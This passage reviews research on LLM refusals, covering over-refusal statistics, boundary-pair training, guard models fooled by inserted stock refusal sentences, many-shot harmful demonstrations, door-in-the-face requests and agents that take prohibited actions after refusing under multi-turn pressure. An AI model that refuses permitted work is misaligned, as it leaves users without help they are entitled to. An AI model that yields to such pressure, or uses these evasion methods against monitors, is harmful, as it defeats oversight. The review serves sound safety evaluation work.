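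López-Ávila and colleagues built boundary pairs by deriving two new requests from each harmful one. Both keep the original's topic, but the harmless request asks for information and the harmful one asks for persuasion or manipulation. For example, one harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in Australia's 2020 refugee policy, and its harmful counterpart asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement of the policy was malicious. Some of the generated harmful requests are clearly harmful and others are borderline. For testing, the team made 1,539 more pairs from a separate, earlier collection of political requests.

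The main comparison added only the harmless halves of the training pairs, about 5,000 requests with the model's own answers, to a training set that already contained more than 32,000 refusals. The training objective for harmful requests raised the probability of the stored refusal, while the objective for harmless ones penalised any departure from the output probabilities of the original model, which had rarely refused.

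Refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2% for the harmless requests in the test pairs and from 91.9% to 87.7% for the harmful ones. In signal detection terms, discrimination improved (d′ rose from 1.84 to 2.89) and the threshold for refusing rose (c went from −0.48 to 0.29). If only the threshold had risen, with d′ unchanged, reducing false refusals to 4.2% would have lowered refusals of harmful requests to about 54%.

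The team repeated the test with a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Before training on the boundary data, that model hardly distinguished between the two kinds of request in the test pairs, refusing 85% of the harmful ones and 82% of the harmless ones. After training, it refused 81% of the harmful requests and 29% of the harmless ones. Under the same recipe, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 91% to 88% for harmful requests and from 53% to 5% for harmless ones.

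Other harmless data corrected other errors. The table shows averages over two training runs with different random seeds, after 12 passes through the data.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | Harmful side of pairs refused | Harmless side of pairs refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe responses on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 96% | 64% | 70% | 0.2% |
| Refusals and general answers | 90% | 31% | 3% | 21% |
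| Refusals, general answers and boundary answers | 87% | 2% | 9% | 19% |

The refusals in the first row came from repeated attempts, the general answers in the second from Qwen3-8B itself, and those in the third from an outside dataset, so the rows differ in more than one respect. Even so, general answers nearly eliminated false refusals on XSTest but left many near the political boundary, and boundary answers removed most of those. Both mixtures also lost most of the general safety gain, measured against the untrained model's 26% rate of unsafe responses.

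The source of the general answers also had a large effect. When the team replaced the outside answers with checked answers from Qwen3-8B to the same requests, refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 15% to 5% in one configuration and from 25% to 4% in another, while unsafe responses rose modestly. The replacement changed both the source of the answers and the checking, so their effects can't be separated.

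López-Ávila and colleagues also tried training on nearly 12,000 harmless requests containing dangerous-looking words, such as "attack" in a discussion of election campaigns. This reduced false refusals on XSTest too. The paper is inconsistent about the effect on unsafe responses. Its main text reports fewer than with refusals alone, but a figure caption reports an increase from near zero.

The evidence comes from a single topic. WildGuard both filtered the training responses and counted refusals in the tests, so its mistakes could affect both the training data and the results. Two runs with different seeds differed by up to 6.5 percentage points on the harmless requests in the pairs. That is far less than the effect of the boundary data, but enough to cast doubt on small differences. Many operators would also want a model to help criticise a government agency, so they would draw the boundary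 elsewhere.

### The parts of a refusal

The response in a training example also matters. A typical refusal begins with a stock statement that the model can't help, then gives a rationale, such as the danger of the requested act. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested these parts separately. They fine-tuned four base models with no prior instruction training on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' data. They kept the requests the same in every version and changed only the structure of the refusals.

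The table shows how often two of the models answered harmful requests from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark and harmless look-alikes from XSTest. An LLM judge counted partial refusals of the look-alikes as failures to answer.

| Refusals in the training data | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful answered | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless answered | Mistral 7B: harmful answered | Mistral 7B: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
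| Statement, then rationale | 2% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| Rationale, then statement | 4% | 60% | 2% | 60% |
| Statement only | 2% | 48% | 1% | 56% |
| Rationale only | 6% | 71% | 6% | 75% |
| Rationale in general terms | 2% | 66% | 3% | 69% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 5% | 80% | 8% | 83% |

Removing the stock opening statement from the training refusals nearly doubled the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that Llama answered. Moving the statement to the end produced about two thirds of that gain. A language model writes from left to right, so after training on refusals that open with this statement, its first few tokens largely determine whether it refuses. Kim and Kim found that the model trained on statements and rationales had a more concentrated probability distribution over the first token than the model trained on rationales alone. When they deleted single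 words from the request, risky-looking words affected this distribution most. For the rationale-only model, the influential words were more often those that carried the meaning.

The rationale-only model still declined harmful requests by explaining why the act was illegal or dangerous and giving no instructions. Mistral did slightly worse, answering 6% of the harmful requests instead of none. On four benchmarks with disguised harmful requests, the average rates were practically equal, at 20% against 21% for Llama and 15% against 16% for Mistral.

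Uniform wording in the training examples seems to be part of the problem, whatever its meaning. When Kim and Kim put the same friendly phrase, which didn't mention safety, before every rationale, Llama answered only 44% of the XSTest look-alikes, compared with 71% without the phrase. Replacing the fixed refusal statement with 15 different versions raised the answer rate from 39% to 55%.

They also tried to tie the statement to particular words by training five models, each with its own keyword, such as "steal" or "shoot". In each model's training data, the refusal statement appeared only in responses to requests containing that model's keyword, about 51 of the 256. Compliance with harmless requests containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72% in the "shoot" model, but stayed between 88% and 90% in the other four. The result for "steal" was similar. The evidence for "money" is weaker than the paper's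 summary implies. Compliance fell from 60% to 36% in the "money" model, but it also fell to 42% in every other model, so most of the drop did not depend on the targeted word. Each keyword had 50 test requests, so the drop for "kill" from 82% to 76% is a difference of three requests.

The same pattern appears without changing the model's weights. Kim and Kim gave the untuned base models a prompt with three general demonstrations and two that declined a harmful request. Llama answered 52% of the XSTest look-alikes when the two refusals contained a statement and a rationale, and 81% when they contained only the rationale. Mistral answered 49% and 72%. Neither model answered more than 6% of the harmful requests with any version of the prompt. Two demonstrations in either format had about as large an effect as fine-tuning on 256 examples.

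### The refusal-cue shortcut in guard models

A guard model that checks responses can miss harmful content when the response also contains a stock refusal phrase. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined whether training data teaches guard models to catch such content. Of the 21,286 responses to harmful requests in the WildGuard dataset, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In the training set of GuardReasoner, another family of guard models, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful".

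The correlation comes from how developers produce the data. Rao and colleagues told several language models either to refuse or to comply with each request, to get matched pairs of responses. They also had GPT-4 write more complicated responses, many of them compliant answers with warnings, because an early version of their classifier had mistaken such answers for refusals. The data lacks responses that sound like refusals but then supply the harmful content. Without such examples, a guard model can reach the right label by recognising the refusal phrase, just as the classifier in the two-feature example could rely on wording.

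Feng and colleagues tested nine guard models from six families. They took responses that human annotators had judged harmful and inserted a refusal sentence at the beginning, middle or end, leaving everything else unchanged. The three refusal sentences came from the most frequent refusal phrases in WildGuard's data, and three sentences that expressed no refusal served as controls. The table gives the share of 282 harmful responses for which at least one of the three sentences, placed at the beginning, changed the model's judgement from "harmful" to "unharmful".

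| Guard model | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

These shares count all harmful responses, including those the guard missed from the start. WildGuard originally caught 67% of them, so the sentences reversed more than half of its correct detections. On a second dataset, with the sentence at the end, the share rose to 59%. The figures combine the effects of three attempts. Each sentence alone changed 20% to 38% of WildGuard's verdicts on the 282 responses.

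The four remaining guards are two sizes each of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers have not disclosed the composition of their training data. Their rates ranged from 6% to 18% in the same test. Smaller versions were usually more susceptible than larger ones in the same family, with a difference averaging about 6 to 7 percentage points across the two datasets and three positions.

Both Nemotron models were trained on Aegis 2 or a dataset derived from it. Aegis 2's developers added 5,200 varied safe responses, some of which explain a danger or offer a different kind of help instead of simply refusing. This variety weakens the connection between stock refusal phrases and the label "unharmful", because many responses have the label without such phrases. But the guards also differ in their base models and training methods, so the comparison supports this explanation without proving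 it. An experiment that changed only the mix of training examples would be a stronger test.

Mistaking the altered responses for refusals does not fully explain the guards' errors. Five of the guards also report whether a response is a refusal. When an inserted sentence changed WildGuard's harm verdict, it also changed the refusal verdict in 62% of cases, compared with only 19% for the larger Qwen3Guard. Feng and colleagues then searched for the internal components behind the error and switched them off in the seven guards outside the Nemotron group. For sentences inserted at the beginning, the average rate of this error fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Average F1 for identifying harmful responses barely changed, from 75.3 to 75.0, so the shortcut was evidently unnecessary for ordinary cases.

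### Refusals that later training weakens

Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model for their own tasks, and even harmless examples can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Both models became substantially less safe, though the drop was smaller than after training on harmful data. The mathematics problems include no requests to refuse, so the training reinforces answering without reinforcing the old boundary on what to refuse.

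Some harmless examples weaken a model's safety more than others. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports earlier research in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a more general predictor from He and colleagues (2024). They compared harmless examples with harmful ones by the activations they produce in the model and by the changes that training on them would make to its weights. Fine-tuning on the harmless examples that most resembled harmful ones degraded safety. A reader can't see either kind of resemblance, so a review that removes only harmful content would leave these examples in.

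Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists three existing explanations: a small group of unusual examples whose training signal conflicts with safety, overly aggressive training settings, and the shape of the error surface. It proposes a fourth, in which fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that routes harmful requests to a refusal. On this account, the model may keep much of what it needs to refuse, which would explain why developers can often restore its refusals. The explanations call for different precautions. If a few unusual examples do the damage, a developer can filter them out, but if the training settings are responsible, the same data would be safe with gentler training.

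The size of the loss also depends on what researchers count. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned Llama models on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and scored their responses for harmful content and compliance. Compliance was generally more common than harmful content, since a compliant answer can be harmless. In the smallest model, which had one billion parameters, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth passes through the data, compliance rose overall while harmful content decreased. This model would therefore appear less safe if judged only by refusals, but safer if judged only by harmful content.

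## How do earlier requests and answers change the next refusal?

Earlier requests and answers in a conversation can change whether a chat model refuses the next request. Experiments have found both assimilation and contrast, and have also found that some models refuse more often after any earlier exchange.

### Demonstrations as evidence about the assistant

One account of in-context learning holds that a language model infers from the earlier answers in a conversation what kind of assistant wrote them, then continues as that assistant would. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, trace the idea to Xie and colleagues (2022), who explained in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. On this account, the model behaves as if it gave each hypothesis about the assistant a probability and updated it with every example, though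 it need not calculate these probabilities explicitly.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, applied this reasoning to safety. They treat a chat model as a mixture of two sources of text, one harmful and one safe. Call them a permissive assistant, which usually answers harmful requests, and a careful one, which usually refuses them. If the permissive assistant starts with weight λ, Bayes' rule gives its odds after k demonstrations:

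odds = λ/(1 − λ) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

Each r is the probability that the permissive assistant would give the demonstrated answer, divided by the probability that the careful one would.

For example, let λ be 10%, and let the permissive assistant answer 80% of harmful requests and the careful one 20%. An answered harmful request has r = 4, and a refused one has r = 1/4. Without demonstrations, the model answers 26% of harmful requests. After two demonstrations of refusing, the permissive assistant's weight drops to 0.7% and the model answers about 20%. After two demonstrations of answering, the weight rises to 64% and the model answers 58%. Both times, the next response shifts towards the earlier ones, which is assimilation if the responses count as the label. The refusals have less effect because the careful assistant already had most of the weight.

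An answered harmless request should make no difference, since both assistants would tell a gardener how to kill weeds (r = 1). Refusals of plainly harmful requests can't distinguish an assistant that refuses only harmful requests from one that refuses anything with an alarming word in it, since both would have refused. An answer to a harmless request that sounds harmful, such as the question about killing weeds, would distinguish them, because the second assistant would refuse it. Boundary pairs serve the same purpose in training.

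For this formula, Wei and colleagues make the strong assumptions that each assistant's answer to a request doesn't depend on the earlier conversation, and that both assistants are equally likely to receive a given request. The formula also treats the demonstrations as independent evidence, so the tenth demonstration changes the log odds as much as the first.

### Demonstrations of refusal as a safeguard

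Wei and colleagues used the prediction about refusals to build a defence. They placed one or two demonstrations, each a harmful request followed by a refusal, before every user request. One kind of attack succeeded against Vicuna 7B, an open model of that time, 60% of the time without demonstrations, 12% with one and 4% with two. For another kind, two demonstrations reduced the success rate only from 59% to 48%. When the attack was optimised against the defended models, its average success rate across three open models fell from 65% to 40%.

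Their theorem explains why a few refusals can be enough. Let Δ be the least that one refusal adds to the log odds of the careful assistant, and let ε be the harm one is willing to tolerate beyond what the careful assistant alone would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. A sufficient number of demonstrations is

k ≥ [ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)] / Δ

Three demonstrations are enough when λ is 10%, the likelihood ratio is 4 (Δ ≈ 1.39) and ε is 0.05. Safety training makes λ small, so the middle term is close to zero.

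The theorem covers only harmful requests. Wei and colleagues called the defence harmless to ordinary use because scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed. With two demonstrations, GPT-4's average on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, rose from 88.1 to 89.4, and Vicuna's fell from 70.3 to 69.8. But the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues showed that general benchmarks are a weak test of over-refusal.

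*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) later tested the defence on more suitable requests, comparing over-refusal under several defences on XSTest and on ordinary requests from the Open Assistant dataset. Over-refusal was consistently worse on XSTest. Defences that use demonstrations usually balanced safety and usefulness better than rule-based checks or the most conservative defences in which a model reviews its own answer, but results varied by model.

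The wording of the demonstrated refusals also matters. Leaving out the stock refusal statement reduced over-refusal in Kim and Kim's experiment. The Bayesian account is consistent with this result if the wording is evidence of what kind of assistant is answering, because a stock statement may be more typical of an assistant that refuses whenever a request contains an alarming word. In that case, a few refusals can protect a model without causing it to refuse many more harmless requests, but only if they seem to come from an assistant that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

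### Harmless and harmful examples in the same prompt

Demonstrations can also weaken refusal. Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that a model is more likely to answer a harmful request when the prompt already contains many harmful requests with answers. Such a prompt could teach the model that the assistant answers everything, or specifically that it answers harmful requests. Dai and Patel added harmless requests that the assistant had answered to distinguish these possibilities. They tested three hypotheses, each implying a different value of r for an answered harmless request.

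| Hypothesis | What determines compliance with a harmful request | r for an answered harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | The number of answered examples of any kind | The same as for a harmful one |
| Harmful count | The number of answered harmful examples | 1 |
| Joint count | Both numbers, with separate effects | Above 1 (amplification) or below 1 (dilution) |

The four models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-4-31B, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3.1-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Dai and Patel gave them 1,404 harmful test requests, each with two random selections of examples, and used WildGuard to decide whether each response was a refusal. Without examples, Llama complied with 34% of the requests, Gemma with 22%, OLMo with 16% and GPT-OSS with 10%.

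To test the total-count hypothesis, the researchers kept the number of examples fixed and varied the share that was harmful. Llama, Gemma and OLMo generally complied more as this share rose, and the differences were statistically significant at every total from 4 to 128 examples. This rules out the hypothesis for these three models. It made little difference whether the harmless examples came from general conversation, from harmless requests that sound harmful, or from harmless rewrites of the harmful examples with a similar sentence structure. The models evidently responded to the harmfulness of the earlier requests, since neither topic nor style explains the difference.

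The paper rejects the total-count hypothesis for all four models, but the evidence against it is weaker for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS's compliance stayed low throughout, and the differences were not significant at any total with the harmless rewrites.

Dai and Patel then kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones. They fitted a logistic regression to the results:

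ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ ln(Nₕ + 1) + β₂ ln(N_b + 1)

P is the probability of compliance, Nₕ is the number of harmful examples, and N_b is the number of harmless ones. The coefficient β₂ is zero if only the harmful examples affect compliance, positive if harmless ones increase it, and negative if they reduce it.

For Gemma, β₂ is −0.201. If the logarithms are natural, 31 harmless examples lower the log odds of compliance by 0.201 × ln 32, or about 0.70. This multiplies the odds by e^(−0.70), or about one half, so a compliance rate of 50% falls to about 33%. The table gives the same calculation for all four models.

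| Model | β₂ | Odds multiplied by | 50% compliance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 0.54 | 35% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 | 53% |

The effect on GPT-OSS is statistically significant but tiny. At its actual level of compliance, 31 harmless examples would raise the rate from about 10% to 11%. Because of the logarithm, each additional example matters less. A single harmless example lowers Gemma's odds by 13%, and so does going from 31 examples to 63. Since the regression builds in this diminishing effect, it can't test the Bayesian formula's assumption that every example counts equally.

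The simple two-assistant account predicts OLMo's behaviour but not Llama's or Gemma's. In those two models, an answered harmless request seems to act as evidence for the careful assistant. Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless examples reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. With 48 harmless and 16 harmful examples in the prompt, Llama complied about 10 percentage points less often than with no examples, which is hard to explain if the harmless examples merely weaken the influence of the harmful ones. Prompt length remains a possible confounder, since every added example makes the prompt longer.

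All the test requests were harmful, so the results don't show whether Llama and Gemma became better at recognising harm or refused more requests of every kind.

These differences between models may come from how they were trained, since β₂ changed between saved versions of OLMo from different stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, β₂ was +0.092, so 31 harmless examples would raise a compliance rate of 50% to about 58%. At that stage, OLMo seems to have generalised from answering harmless requests to answering harmful ones. After preference optimisation, the coefficient was −0.011, which is indistinguishable from zero. A final stage of reinforcement learning left it at −0.012 but lowered compliance overall.

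The paper's abstract calls preference optimisation the critical stage, but its discussion says only that the change coincides with that stage. The more cautious wording is justified because the comparison covers one model and can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data the developers used at that stage.

In a further test, Llama copied a neutral format from the examples in 87% of its refusals, while Gemma's refusals almost never did. Llama can therefore follow one pattern in the prompt without following another, so a model that closely imitates its examples won't necessarily comply.

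### A smaller request after a refused one

In these experiments the researchers supplied the earlier answers, whereas in ordinary conversation the model writes them itself. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, studied what psychologists call the door-in-the-face technique, in which a user asks for too much, is refused and then asks for less. In the original experiment with people (Cialdini et al., 1975), 50% agreed to the smaller request after refusing a larger one, compared with 17% of those who heard only the smaller request.

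Jordan tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. Each of the 60 items asked for a negative opinion about a class of institutions, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent about problems it has long known about. The model received this small request in four conditions:

- **Cold:** the small request opened the conversation.
- **After the larger request:** the user first asked the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed.
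- **After a warm-up:** the user first asked a neutral question on the same subject, such as what services advertising agencies offer.
- **After an unrelated refusal:** the user first made the larger request from an item on another subject.

Jordan ran every item ten times per condition and model. Two LLM judges from other companies labelled each final answer, and an answer counted as compliance only if both agreed. The table gives the percentage of small requests that each model answered. The unrelated-refusal figures come from a separate run, in which the cold and larger-request figures were within about two points of those shown.

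| Model | Cold | After a warm-up | After an unrelated refusal | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 44.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 37.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 35.3 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 51.2 |
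| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 12.0 |

Four of the Anthropic models answered the small request more often after the larger one than when they received it alone. Their answers moved away from the earlier refusal, which is contrast. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the small request less often after the larger one, which looks like assimilation. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to be reliable.

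The warm-up condition casts doubt on the apparent assimilation. Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro also refused more often after answering a neutral question. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered fewer than 2% of the small requests after any of the three openings, whether it had just answered or just refused. If a model refuses more often after both an answer and a refusal, it can't be assimilating to both. Having any earlier exchange seems to have made these models more reluctant to give this kind of opinion. Jordan notes that the design lacks an unrelated harmless opening, which would help separate the effect of changing the subject from that of a refusal.

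The contrast on the Anthropic models is harder to interpret because Opus 5 clearly refused the larger request in only 57.5% of trials. In many of the others, it gave part of the ranking. It answered the small request 42% of the time after a clear refusal and at least 97% of the time otherwise, so some of the jump to 66% comes from conversations in which the model had already begun to give such opinions. When Jordan kept only the trials with a refused larger request and compared each item with its own cold rate, a gain of 27 to 34 points remained, depending on the weighting. Selecting trials by the model's response can introduce bias, but the contrast doesn't seem to depend on the partial answers alone.

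A two-assistant model can't produce this result, because a refusal should always be evidence for the careful assistant. The account would need more kinds of assistant, including one that refuses outrageous requests and answers modest ones. The comparison between the two kinds of refusal gives this some support. On all nine models, compliance was higher after the related larger request than after the unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, and the difference was significant on seven.

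Jordan's explanation is that a model stays consistent with the reason it gave for refusing. A model that declined to rank the agencies because no objective ranking exists can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself. But if it declined to write a script because the script would be harmful, the same reason rules out a shorter version.

A second test fits this explanation. Jordan gave six models requests from public benchmarks that they refused only some of the time. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. No model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger version. Opus 5 answered 13 points less often, but with only 30 requests that drop could be chance. The warm-up no longer reduced compliance, but an unrelated refusal still did for every model with at least 20 requests. This is better evidence of assimilation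 than the opinion questions, because compliance dropped after a refusal but not after an answer. However, Jordan ran each request only once per condition.

The content of a request mattered much more than the requests and answers before it. Jordan rewrote 265 of the refused requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead of usable material, and the models then answered 263 of them every time. Rewriting changes the request itself, so this is not a context effect, but it gives a comparison for judging how large the context effects are.

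### Whether a refusal lasts

After a refusal, many users repeat the request or give a new justification instead of asking for less. Jordan cites a study by Singhania and colleagues (2025) in which the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first response was a refusal. This doesn't show that the first refusal caused the later ones, because a model will tend to refuse a request every time if it is easy to recognise as harmful.

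Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, followed refusals over longer interactions, averaging 14.7 turns. They tested 13 models as agents that use tools to work with files, payments or software. A simulated user pressed each agent to take an action that the scenario's rules prohibited, such as sending a confidential report to an outside consultant without valid approval. The simulated user adapted each new message to the agent's last reply. They measured the post-refusal failure rate, which is the share of initial refusals after which the agent performed, enabled or caused the prohibited action.

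| Model | Harmful attempts initially refused | Post-refusal failure rate | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 8% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 16% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 27% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 34% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36% | 47% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20% | 60% | 33% |

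Models that refused more harmful attempts at the start also kept to their refusals better. The same models mostly refused fewer legitimate tasks, so a general tendency to refuse doesn't explain this. Mistral Large 3 initially refused the fewest harmful attempts and also refused the most legitimate tasks, which suggests that it is poor at telling the two apart.

Asif and colleagues report inconsistent figures for four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. For example, they report that GPT-5.6 Sol took a prohibited action after a refusal in 4% of adversarial interactions, but took one at all in only 2%. The small differences between the strongest models are therefore unreliable, though the gap between them and the weakest is much larger than these discrepancies.

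A model can give in after refusing even if the earlier conversation didn't change its judgement. If it had a 5% chance of giving in at each turn, whatever came before, about 40% of its refusals would fail within ten more turns. Asif and colleagues partly address this by comparing an adaptive user with one who couldn't see the agent's replies. GPT-4o took the prohibited action in 22% of interactions with the adaptive user and 11% with the other user. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 4% and 1%, respectively. Repetition therefore accounts for only part of the failures. But the adaptive user also wrote different requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier conversation on a fixed request.

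A test that stops at the first refusal misses more prohibited actions in some models than in others. About two thirds of GPT-4o's prohibited actions came after an initial refusal, so such a test would have counted those cases as successful refusals. For Mistral Large 3 the share was only about a fifth, because it usually hadn't refused at first.

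## Does a run of harmful or harmless items change how the next one is judged?

Human annotators, guard models and LLM judges often work through many items in a row. A moderator may read fifty harmless comments before reaching a doubtful one, and an LLM judge may receive a hundred sentences in a single prompt. If the other items influence the verdict on a doubtful item, its label depends partly on the batch it was in. Psychologists have studied this influence in people, and their findings matter for AI because people supply many of the labels that classifiers learn from.

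### When people's target becomes rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time for half a second each, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for one group and stayed as common as before for the other.

The researchers then compared the answers to the first 200 dots with those to the last 200. In the group with a stable mix, the two response curves were almost the same. In the other group the curve had shifted, and participants now called some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Most of the recent dots were purple, so judgements of ambiguous dots had moved away from the more common label, which is a contrast effect. The sideways shift of the curve suggests that participants had moved their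 threshold for calling a dot blue.

The same thing happened when people judged threats and ethics. In one study, participants looked at 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to see threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless. In another study, participants played members of an ethics board and decided which of 240 proposed studies researchers should be allowed to carry out. Unethical proposals became rarer after the first 96. By the last 48, participants rejected ethically ambiguous proposals more often than they had in the first 48. The ethics board study is the closest to the work of a harmfulness classifier, because participants read texts and decided whether to allow what was proposed.

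Levari and colleagues also tried to prevent the shift in the dot task. In one study they told participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer. In another they told some participants to keep their idea of blue constant, and offered others money for doing so. They also made blue dots rarer abruptly instead of gradually. The shift appeared every time, though the warnings and payment may have made it smaller. When blue dots became more common, participants became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue, which is also a contrast effect.

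A moving threshold is sometimes appropriate. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime declines. Most content policies are meant to keep a fixed threshold, as the law on assault does. If a platform removes most of its serious abuse, moderators whose threshold shifts will flag milder comments than before, and their counts will understate how much abuse has declined.

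### Feedback and the opposite effect

Research on visual search has found the opposite effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people who search images for a target miss it more often when it is rare. This low-prevalence effect is a concern for baggage screeners, who rarely see a weapon, and for radiologists looking for tumours. People miss some targets because they stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. But they also demand stronger evidence before they report a rare target. This is assimilation, because their judgements shift towards the surrounding images, most of which contain no target.

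Feedback appears to determine which effect occurs. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) ran a dot task in which some participants received feedback after each answer. When blue dots were rare, participants who received feedback called fewer ambiguous dots blue, as in visual search, while those who didn't called more of them blue, as in the original experiment.

A plausible explanation is that feedback lets people learn which answer is usually right. Someone who wants to make few errors should then raise the threshold for choosing the rare category, as in the earlier example, where the best threshold rose from 1 to 2.1. Without feedback, people can't see their errors and may instead compare each item with recent ones.

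Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss an influential theory of such comparisons, range-frequency theory. It holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the lowest and highest values they have seen, and partly by its rank among recent items. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, the judged severity is

J(x) = ½ R(x) + ½ F(x)

where R(x) = (x − min)/(max − min) and F(x) is the share of recent items that are less severe than x.

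Suppose requests range in severity from 0 to 1 and a person flags those with J above 0.5. The drain-cleaner question has a severity of 0.45. If recent requests are spread evenly over the range, R and F are both 0.45, so J is 0.45 and the question passes. Now suppose only one request in ten comes from the upper half of the range. R is still 0.45, but 81% of recent requests are now less severe than the question, so J rises to 0.63 and the person flags it. The person now flags any request with a severity above about 0.36, down from 0.5.

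According to this theory, the shift should be smaller if the rare items are also more extreme, because a wider range lowers R for everything below them. Albrecht and Spektor cite a later study by Levari (2022) in which widening the range this way reduced or eliminated the effect. They also cite work by Devine and colleagues that is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the shift appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's, and a general rule of comparison would apply to both.

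Annotators who label offensive text for AI training often receive no feedback on individual items, so the dot experiments suggest that they would label more borderline comments as harmful in a mostly harmless batch than in a mostly harmful one. Two datasets could then reflect different thresholds for harm even if their annotators followed the same written policy. A developer who merged them would train a classifier on inconsistent labels near the boundary.

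Beck and colleagues (2024) studied tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language and found that annotators' judgements changed with the order in which they saw the tweets. But fatigue and practice can also change judgements over a session. To isolate the effect of the preceding items, researchers would have to randomly assign annotators to batches with different shares of harmful text and compare their labels for the same borderline comments.

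### A learning model that seemed to do the reverse

Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a simple learning model would show the same contrast as people. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network that processes inputs in order and keeps a running memory of them. Theirs had a single memory unit and considered five inputs at a time. Each input x was a number between 0 and 1, and the probability that it belonged to the upper category was

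p(upper) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5)))

Inputs well below 0.5 almost always belonged to the lower category and inputs well above it to the upper one, but inputs near 0.5 could belong to either. In the main training condition, the network saw 500 inputs spread evenly over the range, then another 500, of which only about 10% were above 0.5. The researchers then tested the network without feedback on both the even mix and the mostly low one.

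On the even mix, the network had an F1 of 0.94 for each category. On the uneven mix, its recall was 1.00 for the common category but only 0.61 for the rare one. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that the network favours the category that has become more common, which is the opposite of the human result.

However, a fixed boundary at 0.5 would produce nearly the same figures. With 90% of the inputs below 0.5, about 6% of all inputs lie below 0.5 but belong to the upper category by chance, and about 9% lie above 0.5 and belong to it. The fixed boundary puts only the second group in the upper category, so its recall for that rare category is about 0.60.

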